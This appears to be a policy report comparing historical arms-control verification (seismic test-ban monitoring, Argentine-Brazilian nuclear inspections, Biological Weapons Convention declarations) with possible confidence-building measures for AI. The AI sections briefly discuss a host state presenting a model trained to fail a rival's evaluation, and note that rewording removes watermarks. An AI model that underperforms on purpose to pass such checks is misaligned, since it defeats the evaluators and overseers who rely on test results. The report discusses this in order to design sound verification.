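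President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. Khrushchev replied that a ban was a political matter, but accepted Eisenhower's approach in May 1958. That July, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva. They had data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

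The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, meant to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. They could not agree on how to handle events that remained unidentified. Western governments wanted each one to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

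### Divided by nationality

The agreement on methods lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that new tests in Nevada showed that small explosions were much harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet and American scientists met again that November to examine the data. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, they disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and even the definition of magnitude, the logarithmic scale for the strength of a tremor.

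The Americans related magnitude M to yield Y, in kilotons, by M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton bomb, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this difference greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes were at least as strong as a one-kiloton bomb. The American estimate was 25,000 a year, and the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

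Much of the difference came from decisions about which readings to count. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, which they considered unreliable, while the Americans kept them. With so few data, scientists could honestly defend either choice, and each side's choice suited its government. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no evidence that the Americans had been told to disagree or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments.

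Both sides were wrong about something important. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. The Soviet delegation attacked an American theory that a bomb in a large cavern would produce a much weaker tremor, then conceded that the theory was sound. Later trials with chemical explosives supported it, though the effect was smaller than the calculated 300-fold reduction.

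In 1960 the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of TNT exploded in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as hard as five kilotons would have under the conditions of the Rainier test. This suggested that explosions in Soviet rock were easier to detect than those in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the cavern theory, said, "I personally do not accept the Russian statement", because it came without details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet figure was about right, which would mean that an accurate disclosure failed to persuade a rival who could not check it.

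In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but still allowed underground tests. Nobody built the network that the experts had recommended. Richards and Zavales judge that it would have performed about ten times better than what the United States was asking for by 1963.

### Practising the exchange of data

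The search for a common method continued in 1976, when the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. A United Nations report describes the group's task as making it easier to verify a complete test ban, which nobody expected soon.

The Group held its first full trial in late 1984, about a year after Able Archer. Stations read off the arrival time and strength of each wave and sent these figures over the weather services' telecommunications network. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* records that 37 countries took part and that centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm analysed the results. In 1987 the Group agreed on a second trial, in which stations would also send whole waveforms, the continuous traces of the ground's movement. Waveforms let other scientists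 take the readings themselves instead of having to trust the station's.

Participation revealed few secrets, because most of the data concerned earthquakes. For the same reason, it was poor evidence of anyone's intentions. But the Group kept working when relations were bad, and it produced a tested procedure that was ready when governments wanted one.

### An overestimated bomb

Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 without settling how to measure the size of a test. The treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both declared that they were complying from 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains how geology then led Washington to accuse Moscow of cheating.

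Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, lets them through. A Soviet bomb therefore produced a bigger tremor than an American bomb of the same yield. Seismologists later published formulas relating magnitude (M) to yield in kilotons (Y): M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for a typical explosion in Nevada, and M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for one at the main Soviet site. By this rough calculation, a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would have a magnitude of about 6.08. A Nevada test would need a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit, to produce the same magnitude.

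American scientists knew they had to correct for this. In 1965 an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska had looked like 300 kilotons. But in 1977 an Air Force review panel, anxious not to miss a violation, recommended only about half the correction the data supported. With half the correction, the lawful Soviet test in the example above would still look like 265 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly reported "likely" Soviet violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced the charge to the neglected differences between the sites.

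Seismic estimates also had random error. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. Some officials nevertheless told Congress that the uncertainty would let the Soviet Union test at 300 kilotons and pass it off as 150. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave reduces the error. If each kind has an uncertainty factor of two, using two kinds lowers it to about 1.6 and using three lowers it to 1.5.

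The best remedy was to calibrate the estimates against known explosions. If the Soviet Union revealed the true yields of a few past tests, American seismologists could match each one to the tremor they had recorded and derive the right formula for estimating yield. The treaty provided for this exchange of data, but only after ratification, and several senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates.

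### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside the US government acted first. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American university researchers had the first one running near Semipalatinsk by 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes three Kazakh sites with instruments in boreholes up to 100 metres deep. Soviet staff lived at these stations and American scientists visited. The plan also included three matching stations around the Nevada test site. Private foundations paid for most of the American share of the cost.

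At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev had suspended testing in August 1985. They instead measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which was the information needed in the dispute over yields. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a new agreement moved the three stations elsewhere. The Soviet government evidently found it easier to accept foreign instruments beside a military site while the site was idle.

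Washington was slower to accept the offer. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, although it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from the country. In 1988, an American university consortium arranged a larger network with the Soviet Academy, and this time the Geological Survey was a partner.

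### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. The engineers then calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the estimate to be accurate within a factor of 1.3, but near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Soviet government preferred seismic measurement, which requires nobody at the site.

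In December 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection of translated foreign press reports, gives the timetable. American specialists arrived at Semipalatinsk in April 1988 to drill and install equipment. In June a Soviet transport aircraft took measuring equipment to the United States, and the two sides exchanged data on five past tests each. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* reported that Moscow had never before provided such detailed data. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the Kazakh one on 14 September. The American share cost about $25 million and the Soviet share an estimated 20 million roubles.

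| | Nevada, 17 August 1988 | Semipalatinsk, 14 September 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Cable measurement at the site | 155 to 163 kilotons | Very close to the seismic estimate |
| Seismic estimate from afar | 140 kilotons | 113 kilotons |

The Nevada figures come from press reports. The lower one is from the Soviet news agency TASS, which also said that the planned yield was 140 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated the seismic figure for the Soviet test in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*.

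The American instruments had measured an American test at above the legal limit. The chief US negotiator, Paul Robinson, insisted that the yield was clearly below 150 kilotons. He was probably right, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton bomb may measure from 108 to 182. But American officials had refused to make the same allowance for Soviet tests. Because the governments measured tests on both sides, they held each other to the same standard, which is harder to bend than one that applies only to the rival.

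Each side let foreign specialists work for months at one of its most secret sites. Each also disclosed yields and geological details it had long protected, but only to the other government. Van der Vink and Paine write that Washington refused to publish the data on the Soviet tests even though Moscow had agreed to its release, so independent seismologists could not use it to check the official claims.

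### Leaders first, then measurements

The participants remember the experiment as the start of trust. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the Soviet weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin recalls an American colleague who, having met Soviet people, could no longer imagine a war with them. The center credits the experiment with making the treaty's ratification possible, and the order of events is consistent with that. In 1990, negotiators finished verification protocols that allowed both cable and seismic measurements. The US Senate consented unanimously that September, and the treaty entered into force in December.

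Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic methods had been good enough for years and that the real obstacle was that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX suited them because it works only beside an explosion that the host has announced, so it could not be used to verify a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw these limitations as advantages because time spent on the method delayed a ban. Paine had a stake in the argument, because he worked for the organisation that had set up the Kazakh stations. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurement would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

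The dates support the view that politics came first. The foreign ministers agreed in principle on an experiment in September 1987, before any drilling had begun, and their later agreement let each side use the method it already favoured, so neither could lose. Even then, the talks broke off in December 1988 without agreed wording, and NZPA-Reuter's *Both sides optimistic about nuclear test talks* described them as only "close" to an accord the following June. A Soviet official later told Paine that Moscow had gone along with the American approach to avoid offending Washington while bigger arms agreements were at stake.

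In February 1990 the US government dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. A measured Soviet explosion and five disclosed yields gave officials a way, which a summit could not, to retreat from the accusation without saying that they had been careless. The general thaw also made the retreat easier, so the data were only partly responsible. Testing hardly changed, because both countries had said since 1976 that they were observing the limit.

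The history of nuclear testing gives mixed support to an argument often made by supporters of technical talks, that shared methods of measurement have to come before political agreement. Scientists agreed on a method in 1958, but politicians failed to agree on a ban. After politicians agreed on a limit in 1974, scientists argued about the method for another 14 years. The strongest support comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated between 1994 and 1996. The Group of Scientific Experts had begun full operation of its third trial on 1 January 1995, and Ringdal (1996) credits the group's work with making seismic monitoring the most developed part of the planned verification system. The treaty's network has 170 seismic stations, 50 of which send data continuously. Without two decades of practice, the negotiators would have had to design this network while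 negotiating the rest of the treaty.

That treaty has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network works anyway, and in 2006 it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But several Russian stations that look for radioactive particles stopped sending data in August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said that it would keep its stations running. A host state can cut off data from its own stations but not from its neighbours', and a gap in the data draws attention.

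### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, two smaller rivals, went further and made mutual measurement permanent. In the 1970s, both were under military rule and ran nuclear programmes outside the main non-proliferation treaty, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, after settling a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Civilian presidents later showed each other the plants where their countries had secretly learned to enrich uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or material for a weapon.

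In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country examine the other's nuclear plants. An operator declares how much nuclear material it holds, and the inspectors weigh containers, take samples and check seals to see whether the declaration is accurate. They are specialists from the two countries' nuclear bodies, so they know how such a plant works and where material might go missing. International inspectors check the same facilities under a separate agreement, which reassures other countries that the neighbours are not covering for each other.

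Here too the political decision came first. But the inspections have outlasted many changes of government in both countries and periods of cool relations between their presidents. Inspectors can also verify a process without seeing all of it. In 2004, Brazil refused to let international inspectors look at the centrifuges in its new enrichment plant, citing commercial secrets. The two sides settled on a partial view of the equipment, combined with measurements of the uranium going in and coming out.

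### A comparable measurement for AI

A joint measurement of AI would need a quantity that both sides define the same way, just as yield in kilotons means the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent might be the share of a fixed set of simulated computer break-ins that it completes within a given time and budget. Testers would have to decide beforehand which failed runs to discard and how much help to give the model, or they would repeat the 1959 quarrel over which stations to count.

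The next step could be calibration, which would be cheap. American and Chinese testers could each run their own tests on the same openly published model, in their own laboratories, and compare the scores. Neither side would reveal anything about its best systems. If one side's test consistently gave higher scores, both would know how to correct for it, as seismologists learned to correct for the rock under Kazakhstan. Each side could then disclose results for a few of its own older models, much as the superpowers exchanged data on five past explosions. Governments that already test models together, mostly allies, have had to solve some of the same problems.

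Measuring a rival's current model at its own site would be much harder. If the host kept the model on its own computers and the visitors brought the tasks, the host would see the tasks and might train later models on them. It could also present a version it had trained to fail. A low score would therefore be weaker evidence than a low yield, because a state can't make a bomb seem weaker than it is without something like a very large cavern to muffle the explosion. An agreed visit would also reveal nothing about undeclared models, just as a CORRTEX cable reveals nothing about undeclared tests.

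The host can avoid some of this by choosing a model it already sells abroad. The visitors could afterwards buy access, repeat the test from their own country and see whether the score had changed.

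## Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can check a declaration by weighing uranium, but no instrument can show why a laboratory is growing a microbe. A laboratory that grows anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine needs much the same strains, equipment and staff as one that grows them for a bomb. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have declared such work to one another since 1987, but nobody checks the declarations.

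The convention opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and had 189 members in 2025. According to a United Nations summary (2025), members promise "never, in any circumstances, to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire" biological weapons. Article I still allows them to keep any microbe or toxin for protective or peaceful purposes, in quantities that fit those purposes, so whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends largely on its intended use.

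### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, when talks that also covered chemical weapons were stuck. British officials doubted that inspection could work, since a weapons laboratory might be small and look like any other. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, partly on advice that they were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so the United States had little reason to insist on inspectors to check that its rival had none.

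The negotiators settled for two remedies. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto an investigation.

### Form by form

In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 countries designed the first forms in the spring of 1987, and members extended them in 1991. The table is based on *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that collects the completed forms.

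| Form | What a state reports | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cover sheet on which it can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards or specialised in work related to the convention | 1986, extended 1991 |
| A, part 2 | Research programmes for defence against biological weapons | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern | 1986, amended 1991 |
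| C | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Factories that make vaccines | 1991 |

The forms are most informative when read together. Suppose a country lists a new high-security laboratory on Form A but declares no defence programme, and its scientists publish nothing about the work done there. Each entry is harmless on its own, but together they would give a neighbour a reason to ask what the laboratory is for. The neighbour can ask through diplomatic channels, and the country may answer as it likes.

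Returns are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Until 2006, UN staff bound them, untranslated, into a single document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages. The support unit now puts them on a website, but it has no mandate to analyse them.

### Who files and who reads

Before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed declarations in any year. The number filing was 92 in 2021, 104 in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 9 December 2025 it had reached 117, about 62 per cent of the membership and the sixth annual record in a row, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. Thirty-five states had never filed as of August 2025, down from 62 in 2020. The support unit credits its training courses for much of the increase and warns that participation could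 fall again if donors stop funding them.

Every member state can read every return, but each state decides whether to publish its own. Between 2017 and 2021, states published 35 to 40 per cent of their returns. In 2023 they published only 31 of 104, or about 30 per cent, so outside experts could not examine the other 73.

Officials who have access to other countries' returns seldom read them. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who prepare the returns, and presented the results in a talk transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' returns, while 30 per cent hardly ever did and 29 per cent never did. A third spent more than two weeks preparing their own. The respondents had travelled to Geneva for a workshop on the subject, so officials elsewhere probably read even less,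 although intelligence analysts may read more.

For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024 about the quality of the returns. Many worried about missing or false information. Some errors are innocent, because governments disagree about what counts as biological defence or the official in charge does not know about every laboratory. But several experts thought that states share only what suits them and reveal little that others could not find elsewhere. There is no procedure for sending a return back with questions, so readers often can't tell whether an error is deliberate.

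Shearer and colleagues conclude that the forms have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. This is more striking because 17 of their 23 interviews with national delegations were with countries that file regularly and presumably see some value in doing so.

### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union filed declarations from the first year. They named real institutes and described their work as peaceful or defensive. Some of those institutes belonged to the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat, an agency that officially made medicines and vaccines, ran much of the programme.

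In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988, after the yearly exchange had begun, Soviet doctors presented this explanation to American scientists, several of whom found it plausible. A meeting of specialists can therefore spread a false account, particularly when the visitors bring clinical details and the hosts cannot visit the site.

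Western intelligence services had long suspected a secret programme but knew little about its size, and the returns contained almost nothing about it. The services learned much more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

Gorbachev was in power throughout this period and knew of the programme by 1990 at the latest. His government was violating the Convention while it withdrew the tank divisions that Kydd cites as a signal of peaceful intentions. It may have feared the embarrassment of confessing, or lacked full control over its generals. In either case, the tank withdrawals were poor evidence of whether it was complying with the Convention.

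### Admission and the trilateral visits

President Boris Yeltsin banned the programme in April 1992 and told a newspaper the following month that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. That year Russia acknowledged in the new Form F that an offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, continuing for 17 years after the convention took effect. Russia denied in the form that the Soviet Union had stockpiled weapons, and American and British officials considered the declaration incomplete.

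Pasechnik's evidence had already led American and British specialists to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts delayed them and evaded questions but could not hide chambers built for testing germs in aerosol form. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a wider scheme, the Trilateral Statement. Visitors could go to any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

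American and British teams visited more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. They found large production capacity but could not establish beyond dispute what it was for. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain, including facilities of the drug company Pfizer. Russia insisted on equal treatment and used its visits to raise suspicions of its own. The three countries never agreed on rules for military sites, and the process gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors have still not seen Russia's main military biological institutes.

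Joint research gave foreigners more access than inspections had. From the mid-1990s, Western governments paid former Biopreparat scientists to work on civilian projects, and foreign colleagues spent long periods in institutes that inspectors had visited for a few days. The money gave the institutes a reason to let foreigners in, but not the defence ministry's sites, which had their own budget.

The United States has publicly assessed since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In August 2025 the Russian delegation told other members that it had taken part in the information exchange every year since 1987. If so, Russia took part during at least five years in which it was breaking the treaty.

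### The protocol that failed

The convention's members began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required states to declare their defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, asked about unclear declarations and investigated accusations.

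On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger defence and business secrets without making cheating much easier to detect. Other governments had objections too, but without the United States the talks collapsed. That December Washington proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then in session had to adjourn for a year.

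Companies had good reason to fear inspections. A drug company may spend years breeding a microbe that produces a medicine efficiently. An inspector could carry the microbe away on a swab, and a competitor could then grow its own supply. Supporters replied that hosts would control access under the draft, and that inspectors had been visiting chemical plants under similar protections since 1997. But each protection also reduced what inspectors could learn. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the American government believed that even the minimum an inspector needed to see was more than a host could safely show.

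Six weeks later, in September 2001, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant capable of producing germs, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The government called the projects defensive, and they may well have been, but it had left them out of its annual declarations. Few in Washington would have accepted that explanation if Russia had done the same.

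Mahley's doubts about detection follow from dual use. Suppose that one of 1,000 declared sites makes weapons, and that a visit raises suspicion at 90 per cent of weapons sites and 2 per cent of innocent ones. Visiting all 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms, and any given alarm would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being right. Still, investigators would have narrowed their search from 1,000 sites to about 21. The stronger objection is that a careful cheat would use an undeclared site, which only an investigation prompted by other intelligence could reach.

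### The current working group

Members set up a new working group in December 2022, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group decides by consensus, and in late 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference to adopt the first results. The group missed its target of finishing in 2025.

The support unit calculated in August 2026 that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegations agreed on the section about the yearly forms on the session's last day, after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. Iran and Russia have been the main objectors in recent sessions, while the United States has questioned references to "legally binding" measures. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and no paragraph is final until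 members accept the whole report.

Even if states agreed on the draft, it would not bring inspections, because it provides only for another working group to discuss verification. Russia and China both call for a binding verification system, but doing so commits them to little while agreement is so far off. In 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system for verifying compliance with the convention. CBW Events asks whether such a system might leak classified information used to train it, and whether governments would trust its conclusions if nobody could explain how it reached them.

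### Contacts, questions and false comfort

Supporters of the forms can point to one change in behaviour, which is that governments learn about their own countries. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a return showed them which laboratories their countries had, whom to call there and where their laws had gaps. That knowledge makes theft and accidents less likely, even if no one abroad reads the return.

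An incomplete return can also give other states grounds to challenge a government. In April 1994 the American and British ambassadors confronted South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, about Project Coast, the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological programme. They complained, among other things, that the country's 1993 return had left out much of the programme, which they knew from other intelligence. The return gave them a written statement to dispute, which is easier than accusing a government that has said nothing. Russia's Form F has a similar use, since later Russian officials who played down the Soviet programme had to contend with their own government's admission.

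Gaps in the returns can also serve as a pretext. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which both denied. Formal consultations that September did not settle the dispute, and in November only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation. Russia now wants a new form for declaring military biological work abroad and complains that existing returns omit such work. One expert whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed would have liked the information but could not take the proposal seriously because of the motive behind it.

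It is hard to prove that returns give governments false comfort. No government is known to have become less vigilant because of a Soviet return, and the United States kept accusing the Soviet Union of violating the convention throughout the 1980s. The forms also can't mislead many officials if few read them. A more convincing criticism is that diplomats can celebrate a record number of returns each year while verification makes no progress. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, has reminded delegates that the forms cannot replace verification and were never meant for judging compliance.

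Switzerland answers that the forms and verification can reinforce each other, because some forms could become binding declarations for inspectors to check. That is reasonable, but members have had the forms since 1987 without taking this step. The forms did not cause the verification talks to fail in 2001, and abolishing them would not bring inspections any closer. They are worth the modest effort they take, as long as nobody treats a completed form as evidence of compliance.

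### Laboratories and AI companies

In AI, as in biology, governments often lack the information they need to complete a declaration. Some officials told the support unit that they had no legal authority to demand answers from other institutions in their own country. A foreign ministry would have the same problem if it asked an AI company about its unreleased models, unless a law required the company to answer.

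Things that are easy to list may also stop mattering. Form A concentrates on laboratories with the highest level of containment, but experts told Shearer and colleagues that much dangerous research needs no such laboratory, and that floor space and staff numbers reveal less as production shrinks. A list of large data centres would likewise become less useful if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. Reporting delays would also be a problem. Work done in January 2026 need not appear in a return until April 2027, by which time an AI model might be obsolete.

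Companies would also have reason to resist any inspection that brings outsiders near their AI models, because a stolen model, like a stolen microbe, can be copied without limit.

Biological weapons are illegal, so a state that declares an offensive programme admits to a crime. No general treaty bans powerful AI models, so governments could disclose more about AI with less to fear, but readers would have no agreed standard for judging what they disclosed. Some states want such a standard first. Puscas notes that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insist that confidence-building measures must not replace binding rules, while others regard the measures as a goal in themselves.

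AI declarations might also be easier to check, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while thousands of laboratories handle dangerous microbes. A rival state can repeat a declared test on a model that is on sale, but it cannot get samples from a secret biological weapons plant. If a company keeps a model to itself, other governments would depend on the declaration as heavily as readers of the Soviet returns did in 1987.

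## Proposed AI measures, what can be checked and what states accept

Two groups have listed measures that states and AI companies might take to build confidence. Researchers and company staff wrote one list at a workshop in 2023. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote the other and asked diplomats to score it in 2024. Neither group worked out in detail how one state would check what another told it. Other researchers have since worked on that problem, and their answers differ for chips, training runs and test results.

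### The workshop's proposals

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants stayed anonymous, but nobody named on the proceedings worked for a Chinese or Russian institution, so the proposals mainly show what Western experts thought workable.

A hotline would let a government explain whether a person or a machine took an alarming action. Shoker and colleagues suggest building it on existing military lines. Writing months after China refused the American call about the balloon in February 2023, they thought a line might help only if both sides saw the same dangers. They also noted that, with three major military powers, one could exploit a crisis conversation between the other two. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 comes closest to this proposal.

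The workshop proposed a database of security incidents caused by AI, similar to those that airlines and hospitals use to share reports of near misses so that others can avoid them. Participants could not settle what counts as an incident. It might be a model that turns out to have a dangerous new ability, or a campaign of misuse such as mass disinformation. They also did not know how to get accurate reports from companies that need to protect trade secrets and users' data. The public databases of 2023 mostly collected news stories, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found the same two years later (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They suggest that governments agree on a definition, which would at least make their national records comparable.

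System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results, reveal little that would help a competitor copy the model. Leading developers now publish them routinely, but outsiders have trouble confirming them. A card often describes the base model, before the developer's final safety training, while the public can use only the finished version. Shoker and colleagues warn that a state might exaggerate or understate what its base models can do. They would also like cards for military systems to cover the risk that operators trust the machine too much. Experts disputed a 2021 UN report's description of a Turkish-made drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon, and a card might have given them some evidence.

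The workshop's proposals on content provenance are meant to counter forgeries such as the March 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. One method attaches a cryptographically protected record of who made a file and how they edited it. Another, watermarking, hides a pattern in the output, for example by making a language model produce certain unlikely sequences of words. Rewording can remove a watermark from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. A forger can also add a watermark to a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

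China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar requirement. These laws mainly protect the public at home, and a foreign intelligence service trying to deceive people will ignore them. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states often prefer methods that can't be traced to them. Their more realistic suggestion is that a government mark its own diplomatic and security communications, which it can do alone.

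In joint red-teaming, people from several organisations try to make a model do something harmful. This requires little knowledge of machine learning, so officials could take part and learn what the models can do. More than 2,000 people tested models from Western companies this way at a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Allied governments have since tested models together. The workshop also proposed table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis, and suggested adding AI to an exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre runs every year. Shoker and colleagues admit that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

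The last proposal on the list is for developers to share datasets and evaluations. A company might share a set of questions about chemical weapons that a model should refuse to answer, which would help small developers that can't afford their own experts. But American law restricts what companies may tell foreigners about some weapons-related technology, so many developers test only with information the law does not control. A shared set would probably omit the most dangerous questions for the same reason. Refusals also cover only dangers someone has already thought of.

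Participants saw other obstacles to adoption besides diplomats' limited knowledge of the AI models in their own countries. An incident database needs money and a reliable organisation to run it. Some participants suggested giving states access to shared data if they accept monitoring, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

The proposals that have advanced furthest, such as system cards, content labels and tests among allies, are ones that companies or friendly governments had other reasons to adopt. Their success is therefore weak evidence that rivals would adopt them to reassure each other.

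### What diplomats told UNIDIR

UNIDIR's project ran from 2022 to 2024. It produced a framing paper, a map of the risks, and then a list of ten possible measures with sixteen ways of carrying them out. In late May 2024, UNIDIR discussed the list in a closed meeting with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored every option from 1 to 4 for how politically acceptable it was, and again for how much good it would do. The table gives the average scores that Puscas reports.

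| Measure and option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: promise to write one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| National AI strategies: share good practice in writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Safety standards: exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Safety standards: a new international forum | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI weapons: publish an outline of the method | 3.0 | 3.3 |
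| Legal reviews of AI weapons: pay for training | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Talks between armed forces: scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Talks between armed forces: uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Civilian safety research: each state supports its own | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Civilian safety research: unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Principles for particular uses of AI, for example in a joint declaration | 3.2 | 3.6 |
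| A code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Preventing misuse: stronger national controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Preventing misuse: raise awareness in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates rated talks between armed forces highly on both scales. They were least keen on new institutions, and one participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Puscas thinks that some states feared duplicating existing work and that small delegations could not staff another forum.

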